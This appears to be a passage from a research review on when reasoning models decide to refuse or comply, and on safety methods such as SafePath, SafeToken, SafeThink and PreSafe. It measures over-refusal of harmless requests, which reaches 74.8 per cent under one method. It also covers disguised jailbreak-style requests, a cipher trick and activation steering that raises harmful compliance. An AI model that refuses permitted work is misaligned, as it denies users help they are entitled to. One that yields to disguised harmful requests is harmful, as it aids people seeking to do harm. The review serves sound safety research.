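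How a model learned to use the word "wait" also matters. Hwang and colleagues compared the DeepSeek model, whose training included about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which learned from about 1,000 reasoning traces. Before the jump, s1.1 wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the DeepSeek model. But in the DeepSeek model, the word was about four times as likely to precede a large rise in the probability of the correct answer. With its smaller training set, s1.1 seems to have learned to use the word but not to reconsider as effectively.

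Blocking such words gives mixed results. When Hwang and colleagues suppressed "wait", "alternatively" and other words typical of incorrect traces, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 77.3 per cent, while s1.1's rose slightly. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, suppressed a similar list in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy hardly changed, and its responses were about 1,000 tokens shorter. Both experiments blocked several words at once, so neither isolates the effect of "wait".

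Ding and colleagues also inserted a single "wait" into 100 responses that had none. Over the next 20 positions, the model became about 100 times as likely to write the word again. A long run of "waits" may therefore come partly from the model continuing its own pattern, without any new reason for doubt.

Studies can seem to disagree about whether models reflect more on hard problems because they measure reflection differently. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found more reflection words as problems became more complex, while Kang and colleagues found more repeated answers on easier ones. Both findings can be true, because a model can write "wait" many times on a hard problem before it has any answer to repeat.

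Noticing a problem and fixing it are also different abilities. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when "wait" doesn't lead to a correction, the word may be an unreliable signal, or the model may not know how to correct itself. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for actual changes of strategy, as well as the words that announce them, in more than a million traces from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Only about 6.31 per cent of traces contained a change of strategy, and those traces were usually less accurate. These models are small, and stronger ones may be better at finding a second approach.

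Prompting the same models to reconsider worked better. The researchers first had a model answer normally, then ran it again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." When the model had been most uncertain the first time, this raised accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems by 8.41 percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from the second attempt itself, but the result contrasts with Macar and colleagues' experiments on blackmail, in which adding sentences the researchers had written themselves to a model's reasoning had almost no effect. An outside prompt to reconsider may help most when the model has not yet settled on an answer.

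## When a reasoning model settles on refusing or complying

On maths problems, reasoning models rarely abandon an answer once they have written it down, and on easy questions a probe can often predict the answer before any reasoning appears. Two teams have looked for the same pattern in refusals and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning trace affects whether a model refuses, while Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome is largely predictable before the trace begins and that the trace seldom changes it. The timing of the decision matters for where a safety thought is placed, because the thought can most easily change a decision that is still open.

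### How much the outcome depends on the trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open models. Two small DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-8B are distilled, meaning they learned to reason mainly by imitating a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The team's original 1,946 requests came from five standard test sets. Because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so many of these, the team added 500 borderline requests.

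Five answers from each of five traces gave 25 answers per request. GPT-OSS-20B also served as the judge and scored every answer, including its own:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

The refusal rating is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not. The other two ratings measure how detailed and how persuasive the answer is, and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The overall score is 0 for a refusal and 1 for full compliance.

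The table shows how much the scores varied, measured by the standard deviation and averaged over requests.

| Model | Average score | Variation across all answers to a request | Variation across answers from one trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

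If one trace led to five refusals and another to five full answers, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all ten answers and 0 within each trace. A large drop between the two columns therefore suggests that the trace determines the outcome.

Some of the drop would appear even if the trace made no difference. Suppose 24 of the 25 answers are refusals and one complies by chance. The standard deviation across all 25 is about 0.2, but four of the five traces show no variation, so the average standard deviation within a trace is below 0.1. This effect could explain part of the drop in the three distilled models, but it can't explain the drop in GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers hardly varied once it had written a trace.

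Individual requests give clearer evidence about the distilled models. For one request, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced five traces with average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The ten answers generated from each trace all agreed with one another, so whether the model refused or complied with this request depended on which trace it had produced.

### Opening sentences that decide the outcome

To find where in the trace a model settles on refusing or complying, Yamaguchi and colleagues picked requests whose scores varied widely overall (a standard deviation of at least 0.43) but hardly at all within a trace (0.03 or less on average). If every trace leads firmly to either refusal or compliance, a request qualifies only when two or three of its five traces end in refusal. A four-to-one split gives a standard deviation of about 0.4, just below the cutoff.

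They sampled 32 of these requests for each of two models, cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, and generated ten continuations from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation dropped sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually over the trace.

The team then tested opening sentences directly. For one request for help with a crime, they took five openings that the distilled Llama model had written itself. All five restated the request in similar words, yet their average scores over 15 continuations were 0.00, 0.07, 0.18, 0.87 and 0.98. With only 15 continuations, the gap between 0.00 and 0.07 could easily be chance, but the gap between either score and 0.98 is far too large for that. In five more examples, the highest and lowest averages were at least 0.77 apart.

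The opening that scored 0.07 expressed concern about the request, but the one that led to refusal every time did not. The way that opening framed the request was enough to lead the model to refuse without an explicit safety thought.

The same five sentences had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the averages ranged from 0.13 to 1.00. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1 and may have picked up the same associations between certain openings and outcomes. The team did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

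These openings are a strong example of steering, since restating a request adds almost nothing to the reasons for or against helping. This hardly counts as deliberation. When the model writes its own opening, it arrives at the sentence by chance, and that sentence largely determines whether the user gets help with a crime.

### Predicting refusal before the trace

Ri and colleagues studied the open models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. They used 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which look harmful. Each model answered every request once, and four safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

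The team trained a probe on the model's activations at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. Its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.95, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliance, was 76 to 88 per cent. A second probe, given only the token itself, did little or no better than chance, so the useful information was in the activations rather than the token.

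Probes trained at positions within the request did poorly until the last few, where their accuracy jumped. This is roughly what a causal mask implies, since only tokens at the end of a request can use information from all of it.

Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart refusals and compliance were at each point in the trace:

J = (distance between the two groups' average activations)² / (total variance within the groups)

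If the averages are 3 units apart and the variance is 18, J is 3²/18, or 0.5. In all four models, J was high at the first token, dropped through the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. Five other models showed the same pattern. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports a dip early in the trace when probes predict whether a model will use a software tool.

The dip could come from greater variance among the traces rather than a less certain decision. In the example, doubling the variance to 36 would halve J to 0.25 even if the averages stayed just as far apart. Traces probably do vary more in the middle, where each one covers the details of its own request.

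A more basic limit is that the probe only had to distinguish between requests, not between traces for the same request, because each model answered each request once. It could hardly have told such traces apart anyway, since a model's activations before it samples its first token are the same every time it reads a given request. Those activations can determine the probability of a refusal, but not which of several traces will end in one.

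A probe can score very well even if the outcomes of many requests are still undecided. Suppose a model refuses 35 per cent of requests 98 per cent of the time, another 35 per cent 2 per cent of the time, and the remaining 30 per cent half the time. A probe that output these exact probabilities would have an AUC of about 0.94. The measured values of 0.84 to 0.95 are therefore consistent with a large minority of requests whose outcome depends on the trace.

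### Answers from an unfinished trace

In a second experiment, Ri and colleagues generated eight traces per request, cut each one after 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of its length, and had the model answer eight times from each cut. They measured how much the eight answers disagreed:

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of the eight answers that are refusals. The value is 0 when all eight agree, 0.44 when one differs, 0.75 when two differ and 1 when they split evenly. Eight fair coin tosses would give 0.875 on average, because they often don't split evenly.

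After 20 per cent of the trace, the continuation variance was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as the traces grew longer. An average of 0.2 could mean either that every cut trace has about a 6 per cent chance of producing the less likely outcome, or that 23 per cent of cut traces are equally likely to end either way and the outcome of the rest is certain.

Continuation variance only compares answers from the same cut, so it can be low even when later reasoning changes the decision. If a trace produced eight refusals when cut at 20 per cent and eight full answers when complete, the variance would be 0 at both points, despite the reversal. Ri and colleagues nevertheless take the low values as evidence that later reasoning rarely changes the decision.

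The method is also a kind of forced answering, which did not show the importance of a new plan in the binary digits problem. Similarly, a model that has just begun to question a request might give its old answer if it has to stop there. Yamaguchi and colleagues let their models finish the trace, which is the better test of what decision it was leading to.

Ri and colleagues also found that reasoning does change some outcomes. They collected 32 answers to each request with reasoning off and 32 with it on. The majority outcome changed for between 3 and 30 per cent of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike, while the other three models tended to comply with more of both. None of the four improved on both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Reasoning therefore changed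 how readily these models complied, but did not make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Changes of stance within a trace

A reasoning trace may lean towards refusal, then towards compliance, and back again. Ri and colleagues tested whether these changes matter. They sampled 500 requests, half of them harmful, and generated four traces for each. Three frontier models labelled every sentence as refusal-leaning, compliance-leaning or neutral, and each sentence took the majority label. All three models agreed on 64 per cent of the sentences.

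Between 15 and 34 per cent of traces, depending on the model, contained at least one change of stance. For each change, the team cut the trace just before and just after it, and generated 100 answers from each cut. For example, if 40 answers were refusals from the cut before the model raised a concern and 65 were refusals from the cut after it, the change would count as significant.

In each of the four models, most changes (71 to 92 per cent) had no significant effect on the outcome. About three quarters of all changes came when at least 95 per cent of the answers already had the same outcome. When a change did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

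| Model | Changes of stance per trace | Changes per trace with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The models that changed stance most often had the smallest share of changes that made a significant difference. That share was about 1 in 12 for Qwen3-8B, compared with more than 1 in 4 for GPT-OSS-20B. Frequent use of "but" and "on the other hand" in a trace is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing considerations.

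These figures probably understate the effect of the text. With 100 answers on each side, a rise in refusals from 50 to 60 per cent would not be statistically significant. The answers were also forced, so the test missed any effect a sentence would have had by opening a new line of thought. And the test covered only changes of stance, so it left out sentences that set the initial direction, such as the openings that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested.

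### Does the trace cause the decision?

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they examined different requests. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their requests, while Yamaguchi and colleagues located the decision only in requests they had selected because different traces led to different outcomes. Such requests may be uncommon. GPT-OSS-20B's average standard deviation of 0.045 means no more than about a tenth of requests could have reached the threshold of 0.43. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the upper limit is about half.

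This also helps explain both teams' results for GPT-OSS-20B. The model's decisions can look settled early on average, even if they form gradually for the small share of requests on which it starts out undecided.

When a model nearly always refuses or nearly always fulfils a request, its reasoning trace mostly leads to the outcome the request already made likely. If the model could go either way, the trace causes the decision in the sense that changing a sentence changes the outcome. When the researchers supplied the opening sentence, it could not have come from a hidden decision the model had already made.

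An early decision is fine when the request is clear-cut. A model doesn't need to deliberate before giving a bread recipe or refusing to help someone who has announced a plan to poison a neighbour. Ri and colleagues make this point, and it fits the finding that probes predict answers to easy exam questions earlier than answers to hard ones.

But easy cases can't fully explain why the models settled early, because the models often settled on the wrong outcome and didn't change it. Qwen3-8B complied with 87 per cent of the harmful requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 45 per cent of the harmless ones. The test sets contained many requests that look safer or more dangerous than they are, and reconsidering should help most with those.

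Neither team separated requests that need little thought from those that need more, whereas Boppana and colleagues compared easy and hard exam questions. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a model can't deliberate about safety or whether most of these requests didn't require it.

The results also suggest that when a distilled model could either refuse or comply with a request, a safety thought should have the most effect in the first sentence or two of its reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, a later thought may still affect the decision. When the request itself almost determines the outcome, a safety thought would have to overcome a strong tendency wherever it appears.

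### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can register that a request is dangerous and still comply. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tested this with 20 unsafe clinical requests. The model refused 14 and complied with 6. The researchers found internal signs of concern about safety in both groups while the model was reading, but signs of refusal in only 5 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse. Once the model was writing, signs of refusal appeared in all 14 and in none of the other 6.

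This result comes from too few requests to rule out an early decision. The search was also limited to explicit refusal language, and a trained probe may detect something subtler. Still, the result is a reason to interpret probes carefully, since a sign that a request is sensitive can easily be mistaken for a sign that the model will refuse.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to estimate the probability of refusal and applied it to every token of the reasoning trace. In models with poor safety records, the estimate rose, plateaued at about the level seen in safer models, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

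Yin and colleagues interpret this as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the end. However, all the refusals in the probe's training data were responses to harmful requests, while the compliant examples came from ordinary conversations. The probe may therefore have learned to detect harmful content as much as upcoming refusal. In that case, the high scores in the middle of the reasoning would show only that the model had recognised the harm, as in the medical study.

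Two of their experiments suggest that late processing affects the outcome. The models refused more often when the researchers cut the trace short and made them answer. Harmful compliance fell below 10 per cent when the researchers disabled a small set of attention heads that lowered the refusal estimate at the end of the trace. These models could therefore lean towards refusal early on and still comply.

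### Deliberative alignment

GPT-OSS-20B's gradual decisions may come from its safety training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model to reason over a written safety policy before it answers:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives requests together with the relevant part of the policy, and writes traces that apply the policy and answers that follow from it. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples.
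3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to reproduce the traces and answers. The model thus learns to recall the policy from memory.
4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the second model scores new answers against the policy.

Earlier methods used written rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. It also had to answer without reasoning first. Deliberative alignment is meant to solve both problems.

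The extra time might matter when a model has to work out what a request says before it can recognise the harm. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks how to make a payment that the police can't trace, but writes the request in a simple cipher and tells the model not to reveal the decoded text. In the published extract from its trace, o1 decodes the message, compares it with the policy, notices the attempt to trick it and refuses.

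OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms that both GPT-OSS models had this training. The training could well delay the decision, because it teaches the model to identify the type of request and the relevant rule before deciding how to respond. Given the question about cleaning products, for example, the model might identify a request for safety information, recall the rule on dangerous substances, and conclude that the rule allows a warning.

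The evidence for this explanation is thin. GPT-OSS-20B is the only model with this training in either study, and it is also larger than the distilled models and learned to reason differently. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. They suggest that distillation may teach a model to write text that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully function as it, which would explain why the distilled model's decisions depended so much on the opening sentence.

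A decision reached gradually is not necessarily a better one. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted harmful requests better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless ones, but these are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Ri and colleagues isolated that effect in GPT-OSS-20B and found that reasoning made the model comply with fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones.

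Smaller models can learn to reason about safety in this way and still be unreliable. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on safety traces written by larger ones, then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. Many requests that drew an unsafe response on one attempt drew safe responses on more than half of the eight, so the outcome for these requests depended on chance. The unsafe responses also produced internal states closer to those of the model before its safety training, which suggests that the training added new reasoning without removing the old behaviour.

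### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Ri and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve in Qwen3-32B, but did not repeat their other experiments on it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 200 harmful requests with reasoning off and on, in two large commercial models and two Qwen models.

| Model | Refused with reasoning off | Refused with reasoning on |
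|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 67.0% |

Reasoning changed the refusal rate by no more than 1.5 percentage points. It had more effect on how Qwen3-32B explained its refusals, cutting the share that gave no reason from 18.3 to 8.9 per cent.

The stable totals are consistent with decisions that don't depend on the trace, but they would also stay the same if reasoning turned ten refusals into compliance and ten other answers into refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 90 per cent of the requests about elections without reasoning and 70 per cent with it, while its refusals of requests for defamation rose from 92 to 100 per cent. Each of these categories had only about a dozen requests with one answer each, so chance could explain the differences. Li and colleagues also used no harmless requests, so they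 didn't measure over-refusal. A proper test of large models would need many traces for each request, as in the experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, and enough borderline requests to include some on which the models have not already settled.

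## Raising safety in the first words of the trace

The opening sentence of a trace can largely determine whether a distilled model refuses, so it is an obvious place to raise safety. SafePath opens the trace with a fixed sentence, and SafeToken replaces that sentence with a learned vector. SafeThink adds a short phrase whenever a reasoning step looks unsafe, while PreSafe trains the model to decide before it starts a trace. All four methods sharply reduce harmful compliance, but it is much less clear that they work because of where they act. Some of them also make models refuse many harmless requests.

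### A fixed opening sentence

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained models to begin their reasoning about harmful requests with "Let's think about safety first". They trained only this eight-token sentence and left the model to continue in its own way. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they used 40 harmful requests, plus 40 maths problems with worked solutions to preserve its other abilities. Training took a minute and a half. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they used 400 harmful requests and no maths.

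They also tested the sentence without any training, by inserting it at the start of every trace. This isolates the sentence's effect better because the model stays the same.

The main test was StrongReject, a set of plainly harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each response for refusal, detail and persuasiveness, much as GPT-OSS-20B did for Yamaguchi and colleagues. The 8-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score fell from 37.3 to 0.0 with training, and to 9.8 when the researchers only inserted the sentence. Because the test had only 60 requests, the true rate of harmful responses after training could be almost 5 per cent even if all 60 responses were harmless. On a larger set of 1,000 requests, harmful responses fell from 36.2 to 7.7 per cent with training, and to 20.7 per cent when they only inserted the sentence.

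The wording of the opening mattered a great deal. Jeung and colleagues trained two more versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, one to open with "I think it's a harmful request" and the other with "I can't answer this question for safety reasons". Both gave even fewer harmful responses than SafePath on the larger set (2.7 and 2.0 per cent respectively). But accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 90.4 per cent to 47.6 and 75.8 per cent respectively, compared with 84.0 per cent for SafePath. In one published example, both versions refused a problem about exchanging currency. SafePath's sentence only raises the subject of safety, whereas these openings state a conclusion, which the model tends to follow even when it is absurd.

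The opening position may not fully account for these results, since the trained model sometimes repeats the sentence later in the trace. Jeung and colleagues did find that a safety sentence worked better at the start than at the end, but they also changed its wording.

### A single word or a learned vector

A safety opening can be as short as one word. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, started the traces of the same two distilled models with phrases of one to eight tokens. The word "Safety" reduced harmful compliance on StrongReject from 37.4 to 4.5 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2 to 20.1 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter one. SafePath's full sentence resulted in higher rates, 10.5 and 24.6 per cent.

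A single word contains no argument about whether to help, so its effect must come mostly from steering what the model writes next. Yamaguchi and colleagues found the same with openings that only restated the request.

Yang and colleagues propose SafeToken, a method that uses a trained vector, corresponding to no word, in place of a token's vector. They started from the vector for "Safety" and adjusted its numbers (4,096 in the larger model) using 1,000 training examples, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then placed the trained vector after each request, at the start of the trace. Harmful compliance fell to 2.2 per cent in the larger model and 4.8 per cent in the smaller one.

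SafeToken was less effective on a set of requests whose purpose was disguised. It cut the larger model's harmful compliance on these from 50.8 to 23.2 per cent, while SafePath cut it to 0.8 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that a disguise can stop a model from recognising the harm, whereas SafeToken mainly helps a model act on harm it has recognised. The vector also can't be read, so the trace doesn't show what consideration, if any, it raised.

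### The effect on harmless requests

The main tests in *SAFEPATH* covered harmful requests, general knowledge, maths, science and coding, but did not measure whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Yang and colleagues tested this with XSTest, which contains questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). The table gives harmful compliance on StrongReject and over-refusal on XSTest, both in per cent.

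| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: harmful compliance | Over-refusal | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Qwen3-8B: harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 5.2 | 49.2 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| SafePath's sentence, inserted | 10.5 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 38.0 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| SafePath, trained | 2.6 | 74.8 | 6.4 | 54.8 | 1.9 | 9.2 |
| SafeToken | 2.2 | 11.6 | 4.8 | 37.2 | 0.0 | 11.2 |

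SafePath's training raised over-refusal in the Llama model from 5.2 to 74.8 per cent, so the model had mostly learned to avoid anything that sounds dangerous. In all three models, every method reduced harmful compliance but increased over-refusal. Ri and colleagues also report that safety methods applied while a model runs either have limited impact on safety or increase over-refusal.

Over-refusal varied widely between methods that act at the same point in the trace. In the Llama model, SafeToken and trained SafePath had almost the same rate of harmful compliance, but SafePath refused more than six times as many of the harmless requests. So over-refusal depends heavily on what researchers put at the start and how they train the model to respond to it.

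I treat the 74.8 per cent as a serious warning about SafePath rather than a precise estimate, because it comes from a rival team's test of a single model. The test's baseline scores on StrongReject also match those in *SAFEPATH* to one decimal place, although the two teams describe different graders, so the baselines may not be independent.

Other teams have reported weaker safety results for SafePath than its developers did. Jeung and colleagues reported that Qwen-7B's score on StrongReject fell from 49.2 to 10.4. The paper that introduced PreSafe, *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, reports a fall from 66.0 to 25.6 per cent for the same model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) compared SafePath with a method that trains models on refusal traces they wrote themselves. When both methods used the same training requests, the average rate of harmful responses was 11.5 per cent for SafePath and 4.5 per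 cent for the other method. A complete example of reasoning towards a refusal may therefore teach a model more than an opening sentence does.

### In front of the prompt or at the start of the trace

Yang and colleagues also tested whether SafeToken's position matters. They trained a second vector with the same data and settings but placed it before the user's request instead of after it. The table shows harmful compliance on StrongReject, in per cent.

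| Position of the vector | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 37.3 | 49.2 |
| In front of the request | 41.9 | 64.9 |
| Where the trace begins | 2.2 | 4.8 |

The difference is huge, and the causal mask may be one reason. It prevents the model from using any information from the request when processing a vector placed before it. When the vector is at the start of the trace, the model processes it in light of the whole request, so the vector can affect harmful and harmless requests differently. A vector there is also much closer to the first words of the trace.

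But the vector in front of the request did worse than no vector, which suggests that its training may have failed. Yang and colleagues trained both vectors with the same learning rate and number of rounds, but settings that work well for one position may not suit the other. They did not report trying other settings for the front position.

The experiment also compares a position in the prompt with the beginning of the trace. It doesn't test a vector in the middle or at the end of the trace, so it can't show that the beginning is the best placement within the reasoning.

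### Does refusal collapse at the first token?

To explain their results, Yang and colleagues argue that distilled reasoning models register the harm in a request as they read it, but lose most of the internal signal for refusal as soon as they write their first token. They call this loss onset refusal collapse.

To measure the signal, they compared each reasoning model with a chat model from the same family. In the chat model, they looked for attention heads that influence whether a response starts with "I", as in "I'm sorry", or with "Sure". They disabled those heads and recorded how the activations in each layer changed. The opposite of that change is the layer's refusal direction. The strength of the signal at token t is then:

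Sₜ = (1/L) Σₗ hₗ,ₜ · vₗ

- L is the number of layers.
- hₗ,ₜ is the vector of activations in layer l at token t.
- vₗ is the refusal direction for that layer.

The dot product increases the further the activations point in the refusal direction. Pushing the Llama model's activations along these directions reduced its harmful compliance on another test from 45 to 21 per cent, and pushing them the other way raised it to 75 per cent.

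While reading harmful requests, the chat and reasoning models had partly similar signals. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the chat model but dropped sharply in the reasoning model. Yang and colleagues measured this collapse by how much the gap between the models grew, as a percentage of the average size of the signals. If the signal stays at 10 in the chat model but drops from 8 to 2 in the reasoning model, the gap grows by 6, from 2 to 8. The four values average 7.5, so the collapse is 6/7.5, or 80 per cent.

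The actual figures were 189 per cent for the Llama model, 100 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 20 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter one. This fits the theory poorly, because the model with the smallest collapse complied with more harmful requests than the Llama model did.

There is also a simpler explanation for the drop. At the first token, the chat model is starting its answer, often with "I'm sorry", while the reasoning model is starting its trace, nearly always with "Okay" or "Alright". A signal based on the choice between "I" and "Sure" would probably fall there even if the reasoning model were going to refuse. Yang and colleagues found that most traces opened with words like "Okay" even when the model eventually refused. The Llama model's signal also dropped on harmless requests, where there was nothing to refuse.

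The researchers attribute the word "Okay" to the model's focus on carrying out instructions. In a request for a tutorial, for example, "write" and "detailed" contributed more to that opening than the harmful word did. In the reasoning model, the ratio of the largest contribution from an instruction word to the largest from a harmful word was 3.50 when the model went on to comply and 3.28 when it went on to refuse. The focus on instructions may explain why traces begin with "Okay", but because the two ratios are so close, it explains little about why some traces end in harm.

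The best evidence for the theory is that changing the first token changes the outcome. Adding the refusal direction at that token alone cut harmful compliance to 7.4 per cent in the Llama model and 15.0 per cent in the smaller Qwen model, similar to the effect of safety words. But this does not show that the failure starts at the first token, because an intervention can work at a point where nothing had gone wrong.

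The theory also has to be reconciled with the drop that Yin and colleagues found at the end of the trace in the same two distilled models. The two teams measured refusal differently, so both patterns could be real. If so, the model doesn't finally abandon refusal at the first drop, and there may be another chance to prevent harm at the end.

### Correcting unsafe steps as they appear

SafePath inserts its sentence before the model has written anything, whereas SafeThink waits for a sign of trouble. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, designed it for reasoning models that accept images as well as text. It works as follows:

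1. The model writes a possible next step in its reasoning.
2. A separate safety model scores the trace so far, including that step, on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is 0 or higher, the model keeps the step and continues.
4. If the score is below 0, SafeThink discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely", and samples new versions of the step.

The researchers found this phrase by having GPT-4 read unsafe traces and suggest short corrections, then looking for one that often led to a safe next step without changing the model's predictions more than necessary. "Wait, think safely" brought the safety score above the threshold, but "Wait, think again" did not. Similarly, Lord and his co-authors found that a general instruction to be fair had no effect on people's bias, while a specific question removed it.

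The phrase also made the model write things it would otherwise have written very rarely. Without the phrase, even the safest of 20 attempts at the next step usually scored below the threshold, while two attempts were enough to reach it when the phrase was included. A few inserted words could therefore still redirect traces that would have seemed bound to reach a harmful answer if judged by resampling alone.

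In the model R1-Onevision, SafeThink cut harmful compliance from 69.07 to 5.65 per cent on Hades, a set of harmful requests that come with images. The researchers used a strict measure, counting a request as a failure if any of three responses contained harmful content in either the trace or the answer. But they chose the phrase using 500 examples from the four test sets they also used to evaluate it, so it may work less well on new kinds of request.

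Across six models, average harmful compliance fell from 44.0 to 5.3 per cent with SafeThink, but only to 31.8 per cent when the researchers inserted SafePath's sentence at the start. In some of their examples, the model wrote "Let's think about safety first" and then planned the harmful answer anyway, so raising safety doesn't ensure that the model draws any conclusion from it. However, this comparison is weak evidence about placement, because SafeThink also uses different wording, has a second model check each step, and can discard a bad step and try again.

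### Early correction is enough, but is it necessary?

Ghosal and colleagues tested timing more directly by limiting SafeThink to the first few steps of each trace. With a limit of two, for example, it could correct only the first two steps. They tried a range of limits on three models, using a different test set for each. Harmful compliance dropped steeply as the limit rose from zero, then levelled off by a limit of three, and often by two.

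Once the early steps are safe, the later ones usually stay safe without more help. The researchers conclude that the early steps determine the direction of the later reasoning. This conclusion fits the evidence on opening sentences in distilled models.

The experiment never switched SafeThink on only after the early steps, so the published results don't show whether late correction works. Suppose harmful compliance is 60 per cent without SafeThink and 6 per cent when it can act only in the first three steps. If it could act only from the fourth step onwards, the rate might be 55 per cent, which would mean that the early steps are crucial, or 8 per cent, which would mean that SafeThink works almost as well later.

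SafeThink acts only when a step looks unsafe, so after successful early corrections it has little left to correct, and letting it continue makes hardly any difference. The levelling off therefore shows that late correction is usually unnecessary after early correction, but it doesn't show how well late correction would work by itself.

Even if late correction worked equally well, developers would have good practical reasons to correct early. Ghosal and colleagues count harmful content in the trace as well as in the answer, and a late correction can't remove what the model has already written. Late correction also wastes the computation spent on the unsafe steps. But these reasons don't show that a safety thought influences the decision more when it comes at the start.

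### Deciding before the trace begins

PreSafe moves the decision earlier still. Its developers noticed that distilled models were much safer when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning on, the Qwen-7B model complied with 70.9 per cent of harmful requests on StrongReject. With reasoning off, it complied with 3.1 per cent. But turning reasoning off also cut its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult maths problems, from 50.0 to 19.3 per cent. (Reasoning made almost no difference to refusals in the larger commercial models that Li and colleagues tested, so this problem may be specific to models with weak safety training.)

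The aim of PreSafe is to keep the safer decision without losing the reasoning. The training has two stages:

1. The developers collect decisions to refuse or comply from safer models, such as the same model with reasoning off. They train a small classifier to predict these decisions from the request alone.
2. They train the reasoning model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason as usual about harmless ones. At the same time, they attach a probe that reads the model's activations before the trace begins, and train the probe and the model together so that the probe's estimate matches the classifier's.

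The loss, which training tries to reduce, has one part for each task in the second stage:

loss = loss on the written responses + 0.5 × loss on the early decision

The loss for the early decision is −[p′ log p + (1 − p′) log(1 − p)], where p′ is the classifier's probability of refusal and p is the probe's. If the classifier gives a request a 0.9 probability of refusal, the loss is about 1.47 when the probe's estimate is 0.2 and about 0.33 when it is 0.9. The probe can improve only if the activations contain the necessary information, so training pushes the model to represent the harm in its activations while it reads the request. The developers remove the classifier and the probe after training.

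PreSafe cut the Qwen-7B model's rate of harmful compliance from 66.0 to 5.4 per cent on StrongReject and from 64.4 to 18.8 per cent on a set of disguised requests. Most of the improvement on StrongReject came from teaching the model to refuse immediately, since training without the probe still brought the rate down to 11.2 per cent. The probe mattered more for the disguised requests, where the rate without it was 53.6 per cent.

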